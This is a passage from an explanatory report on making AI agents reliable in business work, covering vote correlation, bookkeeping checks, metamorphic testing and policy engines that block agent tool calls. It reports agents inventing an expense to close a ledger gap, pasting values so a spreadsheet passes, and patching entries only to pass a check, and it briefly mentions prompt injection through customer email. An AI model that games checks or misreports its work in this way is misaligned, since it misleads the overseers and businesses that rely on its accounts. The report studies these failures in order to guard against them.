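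The formula assumes that errors are independent. To test this before the full attempt, the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 steps and found no step that it got wrong both times. But with an error rate of around 1 in 1,000, each run would have contained only about ten errors, so the test could rule out heavy overlap but not a rare bad step like number 10,241. If errors were independent, the full attempt should have had at most one or two steps whose first two answers were both wrong. There were many more when the software accepted long answers and repaired bad formatting, and fewer when it discarded long or badly formatted answers.

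### Which business tasks can be split this way

The puzzle suits this method unusually well because the researchers supplied a correct procedure, a short list contains all the information the next step needs, and each step has exactly one right answer. The researchers acknowledge that an ordinary program of a few lines could also solve it, and a business should use such a program wherever it can. Voting makes more sense for narrow steps that involve reading, such as finding the invoice number in a scanned letter or deciding which of ten return reasons a customer's email gives.

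Avoiding errors is harder when the agents must also work out how to divide the task. In a small trial by Meyerson and colleagues, agents split multiplication problems themselves and voted on each split. They solved all the problems with five-digit numbers and 95 percent of those with six-digit numbers.

Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, studied a business task that divides naturally into five decisions: classifying the goods or services, determining which country's tax applies, finding the rate, checking for exemptions, and deciding whether the supplier or the customer accounts for the tax. Santos created 40 cases, ran each five times, and changed only how many AI agents shared the decisions. One agent handling everything got 72 percent right, and five agents with one decision each got 77 percent. Two arrangements in between both got 83 percent,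 but their lead over the five agents was too small to meet the standard Santos had set in advance.

The five-worker arrangement tended to go wrong on the last decision, which depends on all the others. Santos also inserted a false record with invented content into the process. Accuracy fell in every arrangement, and fell most where the work was most finely divided. Discarding malformed answers, as in the Hanoi experiment, would not have removed this record, because it was correctly formatted. If a company votes on each decision separately, every vote on the later decisions will still start from the same false record.

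### When every run makes the same mistake

Suppose the refund agent gets 10 percent of cases wrong and the company takes a majority vote of five runs. If the runs' errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least three of the five are wrong. The chance of this is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086,

or about 0.9 percent.

Suppose half of the errors come from cases that every run gets wrong, perhaps because the refund policy contains a misleading clause. These cases make up 5 percent of the total, and voting can't fix any of them. In the other 95 percent, each run is wrong 5.3 percent of the time, and voting removes nearly all of those errors. The majority is wrong in 5.1 percent of all cases.

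| Runs per case | Wrong results in 10,000 cases, independent errors | Wrong results in 10,000 cases, half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 280 | 576 |
| 5 | 86 | 513 |
| 9 | 9 | 500 |

### Twenty-seven programs for one missile system

Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models existed. In the 1970s, some proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and a vote decides between the outputs. They hoped that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

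Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

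Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if their failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Many of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. The researchers blamed gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical methods and geometry, since the specification was clear on these points. Students at different universities made the same mistakes, so separating the teams had not been enough to prevent them.

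Knight and Leveson concluded only that voting may be less reliable than calculations based on independence suggest, and they warned that their result came from one small program. Supporters of the method attacked the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused them of misrepresenting it. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment could show that versions of an extremely reliable system fail independently. Writing several versions used to be expensive, but language models have made it cheap, and according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have started experimenting with the method again.

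### How many independent votes a panel is worth

Researchers can express the overlap in errors as an effective number of votes, meaning how many independent votes would carry as much evidence as a given set of correlated ones. They first calculate the correlation between the errors of each pair of voters. It is 1 if two voters are wrong on exactly the same cases and 0 if their errors are unrelated. With *k* voters and an average correlation of *r*, the effective number is

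*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

The formula comes from survey statistics. Correlation makes the average of *k* votes vary more from case to case, and the effective number is the number of independent votes whose average would vary by the same amount. As *k* grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*, so at a correlation of 0.4 even a thousand votes are equivalent to no more than 2.5 independent ones.

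In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this to nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The most common answer among 100 people counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, though fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

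The majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, barely ahead of the best single model's 71.8 percent. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94 percent of the time. More complex ways of weighting the votes made little difference. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation between their errors and lowered the effective number to 1.94.

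People disagreed on many of the items, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible answers. But on the 179 items where at least 80 percent of the people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. When the same models judged which of two responses was better, a task with clearer answers, the panel was worth 1.99. People's errors overlapped less, and Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be worth 5.8 votes on the sentence pairs.

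In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested a panel of ten judges, using five small open-weight models with two prompt styles each. The judges chose the better of two responses in 1,133 pairs with known answers. The average correlation was 0.21, and the ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent votes. The researchers then compared several panels, including some with newer and stronger models, on 400 of these pairs.

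| Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Effective votes | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| All of the above | 11 | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

Using models from different companies did little to make their errors independent. The three strongest judges came from three developers, yet they were all wrong together 7.7 times as often as would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli found that models from the same developer were only slightly more correlated than models from different ones (0.44 against 0.39), and the most closely correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers.

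Mixing strong and weak models helped more, because the two groups tend to fail on different cases. Adding the five small models to the six strong ones doubled the effective number of votes but raised the majority's accuracy by only 1.5 points, and the three strongest judges on their own still did better. The effective number measures how much the votes overlap, so a panel of mediocre judges with little overlap can still be less accurate than one excellent judge.

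An average correlation can also hide a group of judges that fail together. Some judges tend to favor a response because of its position. Hossain and colleagues simulated a shared failure by reversing the answer key on pairs where these judges had backed the losing response. As they reversed more answers, the majority's decisions became less reliable, but the correlation between the votes fell and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, which would have made the panel look more independent.

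These studies compared different models, whereas the refund company would be running the same agent several times. The correlation between its runs is *v*/(*v* + *w*), where *v* and *w* come from the previous section's variance formula. *v* is how much the true success rates differ between tasks, and *w* is the average randomness within a task. The erratic agent succeeds nine times in ten on every task, so *v* is zero and five runs count as five independent votes. The predictable agent always fails on the same tenth of tasks, which makes *w* zero, so five runs count as only one vote. Real agents fall in between. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 67 percent success on CAR-bench and succeeded on all three runs for 58 percent of tasks. These results imply a correlation between 0.59 and 0.79, so the three runs counted as only 1.2 to 1.4 independent votes.

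### Disagreement as an alarm

When runs disagree about a refund amount, at least one must be wrong. Wang, Wei and colleagues found that the share of samples that gave the winning answer correlated closely with its accuracy, and suggested using low agreement as a sign of uncertainty. In Kohli's panel, the majority was wrong on 36.9 percent of the 681 items where the judges split and on 9.1 percent of the 319 where they were unanimous. A person reviewing every split item would have seen 251 of the majority's 280 errors, but would have had to read about two thirds of all the items.

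A split vote is most useful when mistakes come from chance slips, such as misreading a digit on one run. But in the example where half of the agent's errors are shared, five runs split on about 2,250 of the 10,000 cases, and all 500 shared errors are among the 7,750 unanimous ones, so 6.5 percent of the unanimous results are wrong. If the errors were independent, fewer than one in 50,000 unanimous results would be wrong.

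The refund company can therefore send split cases to a person, but it shouldn't treat unanimous ones as proven. Someone has to check a sample of the unanimous cases against the ground truth to find out how often they are wrong. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes to make errors less alike, but they did not test this. When Kohli reworded the prompt for the whole panel, the correlation stayed the same. Bringing in different evidence is more promising. Five runs that read the same customer email can all accept a false claim that the goods were returned, but the warehouse's record of received parcels would expose it.

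## Keeping the books: checking outputs against written rules

Bookkeepers have long checked a company's ledger against the bank's statement. The two records come from independent sources, so a mistake in one is unlikely to appear in the other. Many bookkeeping rules are precise enough for a program to apply, so bookkeeping already has much of the specification that other kinds of work lack.

In double-entry bookkeeping, every transaction changes at least two accounts, with a debit to one and an equal credit to another. When the refund company pays a customer, for example, a debit reduces the account for refunds it owes, and a credit reduces its cash. Total debits must equal total credits. The cash account must also match the bank statement, and every entry must cite a document such as an invoice.

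A program can test all of this from the finished entries alone. It doesn't matter whether the agent opened the invoice before or after the bank statement, or whether another run would have ended differently. The check therefore needs only one run, whereas voting needs several, and it always gives the same result for the same entries. If debits and credits differ, there is certainly a mistake, but entries can balance and still be wrong.

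### Wrong entries that pass every rule

Suppose the company's bank statement shows two payments on July 3: $540 to a customer who returned a desk, and $1,200 to a supplier for a warehouse scanner. The agent correctly credits cash for both but puts both debits in the wrong account.

| Payment | Correct debit | Agent's debit | Document the agent cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| $540 refund | Refunds owed | Miscellaneous expenses | Bank statement |
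| $1,200 scanner | Equipment | Office supplies | Supplier's invoice |

Debits equal credits, the cash account matches the bank, and each entry cites a real document. But the company will use the scanner for years, and the books now show its whole cost as a July expense. The refund entry is worse, because the agent couldn't find the return slip, saw that the ledger showed $540 more cash than the bank did, and invented an expense to close the gap. The ledger still shows that the company owes the customer $540, so someone may pay the refund again.

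Adding a rule that the account for refunds owed must match the list of returns awaiting payment would expose the invented expense. The scanner error is harder to catch. A rule that every purchase over $1,000 counts as equipment would catch it, but would also reject a correct entry for $1,200 of packing tape.

### From a pile of documents to a balance sheet

Tests of bookkeeping agents need cases with known answers. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) generated them from business scenarios, accounting policies, tax rules and document templates that people wrote. A program chose a set of transactions, calculated the correct entries and balance sheet, then filled in the matching invoices, contracts and bank statements and added irrelevant documents. A certified accountant reviewed 143 of the cases and rejected none.

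In one case, a manufacturer buys raw materials from a British supplier for £37,480.16, or $49,601.24 at that day's exchange rate. The pound rises before the manufacturer pays, so the payment costs $51,422.78. The correct books show materials worth $49,601.24 and a currency loss of $1,821.54. To produce these entries, a model has to connect the invoice, an exchange-rate notice, a payment notice and a line in the bank statement. If it recorded the whole $51,422.78 as materials, the books would still balance and match the bank statement.

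The test has 710 cases, and the hardest contain 25 to 35 documents. In 480 cases, the documents are consistent, and the model must produce the entries and a final balance sheet. The researchers scored the balance sheet each model reported. They also used ordinary software to apply the model's entries to the opening balances, and scored the resulting balance sheet.

| Model | Reported balance sheet correct | Balance sheet from its own entries correct | Entries submitted, as a share of the number expected |
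|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% | 91% |
| Grok-4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% | 94% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% | 53% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% | 94% |

Four of the models often wrote entries that led to the right balance sheet but then reported a wrong one. A business can avoid this error by having the agent write only the entries and accounting software add them up. That would more than double Gemini 3 Flash's share of correct balance sheets. All six models are well behind the strongest of late 2026, and five of them ran without preliminary reasoning, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best agents can do now.

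Citations were a bigger problem. On a smaller set of cases, 52 percent of Gemini's entries with the right accounts and amount cited the wrong documents. A stronger instruction about citations lowered that share by only 1.4 percentage points, while removing the irrelevant documents lowered it by 26.4. A rule that every entry must cite a document would have passed nearly all of the wrongly cited entries, because it checks only whether a citation exists. To check whether the citation is right, a program would have to compare the entry's amount, date and supplier with those in the document.

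### Errors that carry over from month to month

Each month's accounts start from the previous month's closing balances, so an uncorrected error stays in the books. In 2025, the New York research group Penrose Labs tested how models handle this with AccountingBench, which gave them a year of financial records from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) reports that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1 percent of a certified accountant's after the first month, but were later off by more than 15 percent, or about half a million dollars. Models sometimes recorded transactions before correctly interpreting the source data, then struggled to correct them and eventually stopped trying.

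A rule that July's closing balance must equal its opening balance plus July's entries won't catch an error made in March, because the opening balance already includes that error. To catch such errors, the company has to compare its accounts with outside records every month.

More recent models still rarely complete a whole accounting task. In *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp*, Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train and test AI models, reports running nine models eight times on each task. Claude Fable 5 did best on a typical attempt, meeting 56.4 percent of the experts' criteria. No model fully solved more than 21.5 percent of the tasks, even with eight tries at each.

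### Most mistakes are not in the arithmetic

Rules like "debits equal credits" mainly catch errors in calculation and copying. In *FinVerify*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026) sorted 190 wrong answers from agents that analyze company reports and found that few were errors of this kind.

| Kind of error | Answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing, wrong or unsupported evidence | 145 | Used the wrong table and reported that Walmart's income outside the US fell 8.9 percent, when it rose 65.6 percent |
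| Wrong definition, method or interpretation | 32 | Called 43.3 percent of Apple's lease obligations a majority |
| Figures that are not comparable | 8 | Divided a Caterpillar segment's revenue by the wrong total |
| Wrong period | 3 | Compared Walmart's figure for 2025 with Tesla's for 2024 |
| Arithmetic, sign or accounting rule | 2 | Calculated a $6 million fall in Citibank's pension expense and reported a rise |

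A language model did the sorting and no person checked it, so the exact counts are uncertain. But Gemini's errors in FinBalance follow a similar pattern. Gemini made 202 arithmetic errors, compared with 1,033 missing entries and 3,890 entries that cited the wrong documents.

The strongest models also copy numbers correctly and then misdescribe them. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) asked how many shares of the game publisher Take-Two the Point72 investment group held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which appears in the filings but is the holding of only one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares. A check that only looks for the number in the source would accept the answer. Errors of this kind, which the researchers call "right number, wrong account", made up 67.5 to 81.8 percent of the faulty claims from GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and a DeepSeek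 model. The agents had only a basic keyword search, so they may sometimes have missed the right document.

Guan and colleagues also gave the name FinVerify to a system they built to catch such errors. A language model lists each number behind an answer, with its period, unit, company and a word-for-word quote from the source. A program discards any quote that isn't in the source. Fixed rules then determine which checks apply, such as whether two figures cover the same period or whether the official formula gives the reported result. The system accepts an answer only if it passes every check that applies, and rejects it if a check proves an error. If the evidence is insufficient, it abstains, which leaves the answer for a person to review.

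The researchers tried the system on 357 agent answers, including the 190 wrong ones, and compared it with a language model acting as a judge.

| Method | Wrong answers accepted (of 190) | Correct answers accepted (of 167) |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 190 | 167 |
| Language model as judge | 120 | 155 |
| FinVerify | 21 | 69 |

FinVerify let through far fewer errors, but it also rejected 65 correct answers and abstained on 33. The comparison favors FinVerify because the researchers designed its checks around these same wrong answers, and because the judge couldn't see all the filings that FinVerify used.

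The system did much better on 600 questions about subtotals in financial statements, where companies had filed the components in machine-readable form. Of 96 wrong numbers, it rejected 94 and accepted one. When it had only a passage of text and a table, it was about as precise as the judge. The refund company can expect a similar difference. A program can reliably recalculate a refund from the order record, but it has much less information for deciding whether a complaint falls under a particular clause of the refund policy.

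### Right results from wrong formulas

A program that checks work against the correct answer can still pass faulty work. In *MBABench*, Yen, Poeltl and colleagues (2026) had agents build complete financial spreadsheets, such as a model of a company that an investor might buy. In one spreadsheet, the formulas meant to add up a company's results over the previous four quarters covered the wrong range of quarters, but the quarterly figures were so similar that the total still matched the answer key. In another task, a trading simulation with over 1,000 rows, the agent calculated the right values elsewhere and pasted them in without any formulas.

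Both spreadsheets would mislead anyone who changed an assumption. In the simulation, the pasted results would not change at all. A language model inspected the formulas as well as the results to find such faults, and it agreed with experts on 92 percent of 408 judgments. The best agent scored 92.4 out of 100 on easy tasks but only 72.6 on moderately hard ones.

A program could also expose both faults by changing an input and checking the result. Doubling a figure from outside the four quarters should leave the total for those quarters the same, while doubling a price in the simulation should change the results that depend on it.

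### Testing without an answer key

Metamorphic testing checks how outputs change when inputs change. It is useful when nobody knows the correct answer. For example, a tester may not know the sine of some large number, but adding 2π to the number should leave its sine unchanged. A rule like this is called a metamorphic relation.

Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*, applied the method to OpenTaxSolver, a free program for US tax returns. Experts would take far too long to work out the right tax for thousands of invented taxpayers, but the law implies how the results for similar taxpayers should compare. If two taxpayers differ only in age, for instance, the older one should not get a smaller refund. The researchers wrote 16 such relations for the 2020 tax year and generated tens of thousands of test cases. Among other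 bugs, they found that the software did not enforce the rule barring married people who file separately from a credit for low earners.

A simple relation can miss a serious error. Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software*, give the example of a tax of 10 percent on the first $11,600 of income and 12 percent on the next part. Someone who earns $20,000 owes

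0.10 × 11,600 + 0.12 × 8,400 = $2,168.

A faulty program that charges 12 percent on all income calculates a tax of $2,400. It still passes the test that more income should never mean less tax, other things being equal.

The researchers therefore compare rates of change across three incomes. One of their examples uses $35,000, $40,525 and $48,000, in a year when the rate rises from 12 to 22 percent at $40,525. Between the two lower incomes, the tax rises by 12 cents per extra dollar. Between the lowest and the highest, it should rise by

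(0.12 × 5,525 + 0.22 × 7,475) / 13,000 = 0.1775,

or nearly 18 cents. The test requires only that the second figure be larger than the first. A flat tax fails because both figures are the same. A program that charged 25 percent instead of 22 would pass, however.

Relations can also contain mistakes. Another formula in the same paper is meant to reject flat taxes, but it requires two such rates to differ by less than 0.12. Under a flat tax the two rates are equal, so the flat tax passes.

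Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues used these tests to improve tax software that AI agents had written from official publications. They generated each program ten times and scored each version against a reference program they had written by hand. On the hardest task, retirement income, the worst of the ten programs by GPT-4o mini passed 45 percent of the test cases. Simple relations raised this to 55 percent and the three-income tests to 69 percent. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 78, 86 and 93 percent. The three-income tests also increased token use about fourfold. The researchers warn that their relations don't cover every kind of error and that their reference program may contain bugs.

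The refund company could test its agent in the same way. Changing a customer's name should not affect the refund, and returning an extra item should not reduce it. The Princeton researchers used the same principle when they rephrased requests. Since the agent's results also vary by chance, the company would need to run both versions of the case several times and compare the usual results.

### When the procedure matters too

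Some laws and company policies prescribe the steps an agent must take, even when those steps don't affect whether the books balance. In the United States, a bank customer who reports a payment error by phone may have to confirm it in writing. If so, a federal rule called Regulation E requires the bank to tell the customer during the call and give an address for the confirmation. An agent that does this and one that doesn't can file identical disputes, so a check of only the final state of the database would pass both.

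*CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) grades the result and the procedure separately on 120 customer service tasks in banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. It uses 53 rule cards based on regulations, each of which links a legal requirement to the evidence that should appear in the conversation record. A program checks matters such as the order of steps, and GPT-5.6 Sol judges the wording, for example whether the agent made promises it couldn't keep.

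Seven models did each task once, for 840 runs. The agent achieved the right result in 582 runs, but only 116 of those also passed the procedure check. Judging by results alone would have missed a procedural failure in four out of five apparently successful runs. It would also have hidden differences between models. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.1 both got the right result in 77.5 percent of runs, but DeepSeek V4 Flash passed both checks in 13.3 percent and GLM-5.1 in 21.7 percent.

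These figures depend heavily on the language model that judged the wording, which alone flagged 329 of the 466 procedural failures among the successful runs. An expert also reviewed 120 runs and agreed with the judge on 88 percent of them. Where they disagreed, the judge was too lenient on 10 runs and too strict on 4. The researchers had used these same runs to refine the judge, so it may do worse on new ones.

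Some failures would not have broken the law. Agents often broke a rule that requires them to read an insurance policy summary before checking whether the caller has authority to act. That rule comes from company practice, not from the regulations. Another rule forbids agents to submit requests themselves, because separate software normally does this in the test. When the researchers let GPT-5.4 submit requests directly, the share of runs that passed both checks fell from 20.8 to 0.8 percent. When they dropped the checks on who submits, the share was 18.3 percent.

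### Incomplete rules, and agents that can see them

A check can catch only the errors that its specification covers, and writing a complete specification is difficult even in a field with as many rules as accounting. Zhu and colleagues counted 216 rules that affect the answers in their test. Only 22 came from an outside authority, such as the instructions for a US government form. The other 194 were the researchers' own choices, and they note that other reasonable choices would have given different answers. Once chosen, the rules were clear enough that a programmer who independently rewrote them as code got the same value in 443 of 444 sampled cases.

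Another problem is that an agent that can see the check may find a way to pass it without doing the work, as with the invented $540 expense. Tumpati and colleagues came close to testing this. When a model's reported balance sheet disagreed with its own entries, software listed the differences and the model got one chance to revise. The share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points for the three models in this experiment.

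The same feedback made the models worse at recognizing documents that could not be reconciled. In 230 of the 710 FinBalance cases, the documents contradict each other, for instance because a seller charges no sales tax, relying on an expired exemption certificate. The right response is to report the contradiction and leave the balance sheet blank. After the feedback, Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate on these cases fell by 52 percentage points, Qwen's by 17 and Gemini's by 13. The experiment included only 23 such cases, so the drops for Qwen and Gemini amount to four and three cases. The researchers attribute the drops to the list of differences, which pushes a model to make the numbers agree instead of checking whether the documents are consistent.

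This matters to any company that sends rejected work back to its agent. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 entries are wrong and the check catches 800 of them. If a bookkeeper corrects those 800, 200 errors remain. Suppose instead that the agent gets the 800 back with an error message, corrects 500 properly, and changes the other 300 only enough to make them balance. Every entry now passes the check, but those 300 are still wrong, as are the 200 it missed the first time, so 500 errors remain.

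The company can reduce this risk by comparing the books with records the agent cannot edit, such as the bank's statement. It can also keep some rules out of the agent's instructions and error messages, and have a bookkeeper review entries that passed only on a second attempt. The agent should also be allowed to report that it cannot reconcile the documents, so that it can finish the job without inventing an entry.

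## A refund limit the agent cannot exceed: formal rules enforced on actions

Bookkeeping rules catch errors in finished work, but by then a payment to the wrong account may be gone. To prevent some of these errors, a company can use a policy engine, which is software that sits between the agent and its tools and permits or blocks each requested action according to fixed rules. This works because a language model can't move money itself. It writes a request to use a payment tool, which ordinary software carries out. If the policy engine blocks every refund of $500 or more, the agent can't issue one on any run, however unpredictable it is.

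Putting the refund limit in the agent's instructions does not guarantee that the agent will stay within it, because the model can misread or ignore those instructions. A customer's email can also contain text designed to make the model follow new instructions, an attack called prompt injection. For these reasons, AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* recommends treating the model as untrusted and keeping the controls outside it.

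### A refund request at the gateway

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a policy engine called AgentCore Policy, and AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced its full release on March 3. The agent sends every tool request to a gateway, and the gateway passes the request on only if the policy engine permits it. Companies write the rules in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for this purpose. This rule permits refunds under $500:

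```
permit (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount < 500 };
```

The principal is the user the agent is acting for, the action is the tool the agent is trying to use, and the resource is the gateway. The last line refers to the amount in the agent's request.

Suppose the agent tries to refund $540 for a returned desk. It writes a request with the order number and the amount, and the gateway holds the request while the engine checks it against the rules. The engine takes the user's identity from a login token, which the model cannot change. The rule permits refunds of less than $500, so it would allow one of $54.04 but doesn't apply to this one. No other rule permits the refund, so the engine denies it by default, and the payment tool never receives the request. The gateway also logs the decision, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock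 AgentCore*.

A company can also write rules that forbid an action, such as refunds on orders more than 90 days old. A forbid rule always overrides a permit rule, regardless of their order. A request has to match only one permit rule. If the company wrote one permit rule for refunds under $500 and another for customers who have proved their identity, an unverified customer could get $400 and a verified customer could get $4,000. To require both conditions, the company has to put them in the same permit rule or replace the second rule with one that forbids refunds to unverified customers.

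### What a solver can check about the rules

Mistakes like this are hard to spot in a long list of rules. AWS therefore translates the rules into mathematical formulas and gives them to a solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that there are none. Testers can try only some of the possible requests, whereas the solver's answer covers all of them. AWS gives these examples:

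| Fault | Example | What the solver finds |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that never applies | Permits refunds to customers whose tier is both gold and platinum | No request can meet the condition |
| Excessive permission | Permits a bulk discount on orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 | Every order meets the condition |
| Conflict | One rule permits refunds under $100 to gold customers, and another forbids refunds under $500 to gold and platinum customers | The second rule cancels the first |
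| An edit that loosens a rule | The ban on discounts for limited editions now applies only above 200 items | An order for 73 limited-edition items used to fail and now passes |

The last fault is easy to miss because the administrator added a condition, which seems to make the rule stricter. The solver finds it by searching for a request that the new rules permit and the old ones deny.

The solver can't determine whether $500 is a sensible limit or whether the number in the rule is in dollars. The engine compares plain numbers, so if the payment tool uses cents, the rule above permits only refunds under $5.

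### From plain English to a formal rule

Companies that don't want to write Cedar themselves can supply a document in plain English. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes how software splits the document into individual rules and sets aside those the engine can't enforce, such as a rule that agents should always act in the customer's best financial interest. The software translates the rest, and a validator checks that each result is well formed and refers to tools that exist. If the validator finds an error, the software uses the error message to try the translation again.

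A valid rule can still have the wrong meaning. For example, a limit of three transfers an hour could apply to each caller or to each account, and the translated rule can use only one of these meanings. AWS warns that validation can't confirm that a rule means what its author intended, and tells customers to compare each rule with the original sentence.

All of this is AWS's account of its own product. It says that feedback from the solver significantly improves the translations, but gives no figures. Research on similar translations gives reason for caution. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of language models' translations had the right meaning. The models were translating into a language for describing planning problems, which may be harder than translating a refund limit.

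### Ten refunds under the limit

Suppose the agent misunderstands a complaint and requests ten refunds of $450 for one customer. A Cedar rule checks each request separately, and each is under the $500 limit, so the customer gets $4,500.

In the summer of 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can also refer to earlier actions, as InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports. AgentCore now supports it. The engine keeps a history of the requests, results and errors in each session, and can add up the amounts. If the cap were $1,000 an hour and an agent attempted three $450 refunds within an hour, the engine would allow the first two and deny the third, which would bring the total to $1,350.

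A rule that caps a total has to count the right events. InfoQ describes an agent that requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same time under a $5,000 cap. If the rule counts only completed transfers, the total is still zero when each request arrives, and all three pass. If the rule counts requests instead, which takes a one-word change, the engine denies the third.

The history covers only one session. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* warns that a limit of this kind is "not a security control against a determined caller". The caller supplies the session ID and can reset the count by starting a new session. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a rule also can't use history more than 24 hours old.

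The refund company would probably treat each customer conversation as a session, so the cap would stop ten refunds in one conversation but not ten refunds spread across ten conversations. The gateway can also limit how many requests a user makes per minute, as AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* explains, but this doesn't limit the total amount refunded. To cap its total refunds for the day, the company would need a limit in the payment system.

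Rules about history also make the whole set of rules harder to check, because the solver that looks for conflicts and excessive permission in Cedar rules can't analyze them. AWS gives this as its reason for creating a separate language instead of extending Cedar.

### No refund before verification

Temporal logic is a mathematical notation for statements about the order of events. Engineers have long used it to specify how hardware and software should behave. The rule that an agent must verify a customer's identity before issuing a refund looks like this:

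□ ∀*c* (refund(*c*) → ◆ verified(*c*))

The square means "at every step", ∀*c* means "for every customer *c*", and the diamond means "at some earlier step". The formula requires that whenever the agent refunds a customer, it has already verified that same customer.

| Actions in order | Does the run obey the rule? |
|---|---|
| Verify Davis, refund Davis | Yes |
| Refund Davis, verify Davis | No |
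| Verify Davis, refund Li | No |
| Verify Davis, refund nobody | Yes |

The third run breaks the rule only because *c* must be the same customer in both places. A rule requiring only that the agent has verified somebody would allow it. Some versions of temporal logic also allow time limits. One of AWS's examples permits a transfer only if the agent has verified the caller for the same account in the past 15 minutes.

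### Enforcing the rules while the agent writes

A gateway receives a request after the model has finished writing it. Agent-C, a system presented in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), intervenes while the model is still generating the request.

In one Agent-C example, a customer named Sofia Li wants to return a camera, and the model starts by requesting the details of her order. Agent-C adds this request to its record of the run and looks up who owns the order. It then uses a solver to check whether the record *τ* and the rules *Ψ* are satisfiable together (*τ* ∧ *Ψ*), meaning that the run could still continue in some way that obeys all the rules. The rules require the agent to verify Li before opening her order. It hasn't done so, and verifying her afterwards would not satisfy them, so the check fails and Agent-C discards the request.

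With an open-weight model, Agent-C can go back to the point where the model chose the tool and have it choose again, with a penalty on the choice that failed. Providers of closed models don't reveal the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C has those models write a new request from the beginning. If the model keeps failing, Agent-C records an error message for the model to read at its next step. With a small Qwen model on the shop tasks, going back to the choice of tool used 40 percent fewer output tokens than starting over.

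The researchers tested Agent-C on the simulated shop and airline desks. They counted a task as solved only if the agent also followed the rules.

| Test and model | Runs that complied, without and with Agent-C | Tasks solved, without and with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Shop, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Shop, GPT-5 | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| Shop, Qwen3-32B | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% |
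| Airline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |
| Airline, Qwen3-32B | 35.3% → 100% | 17.3% → 35.8% |

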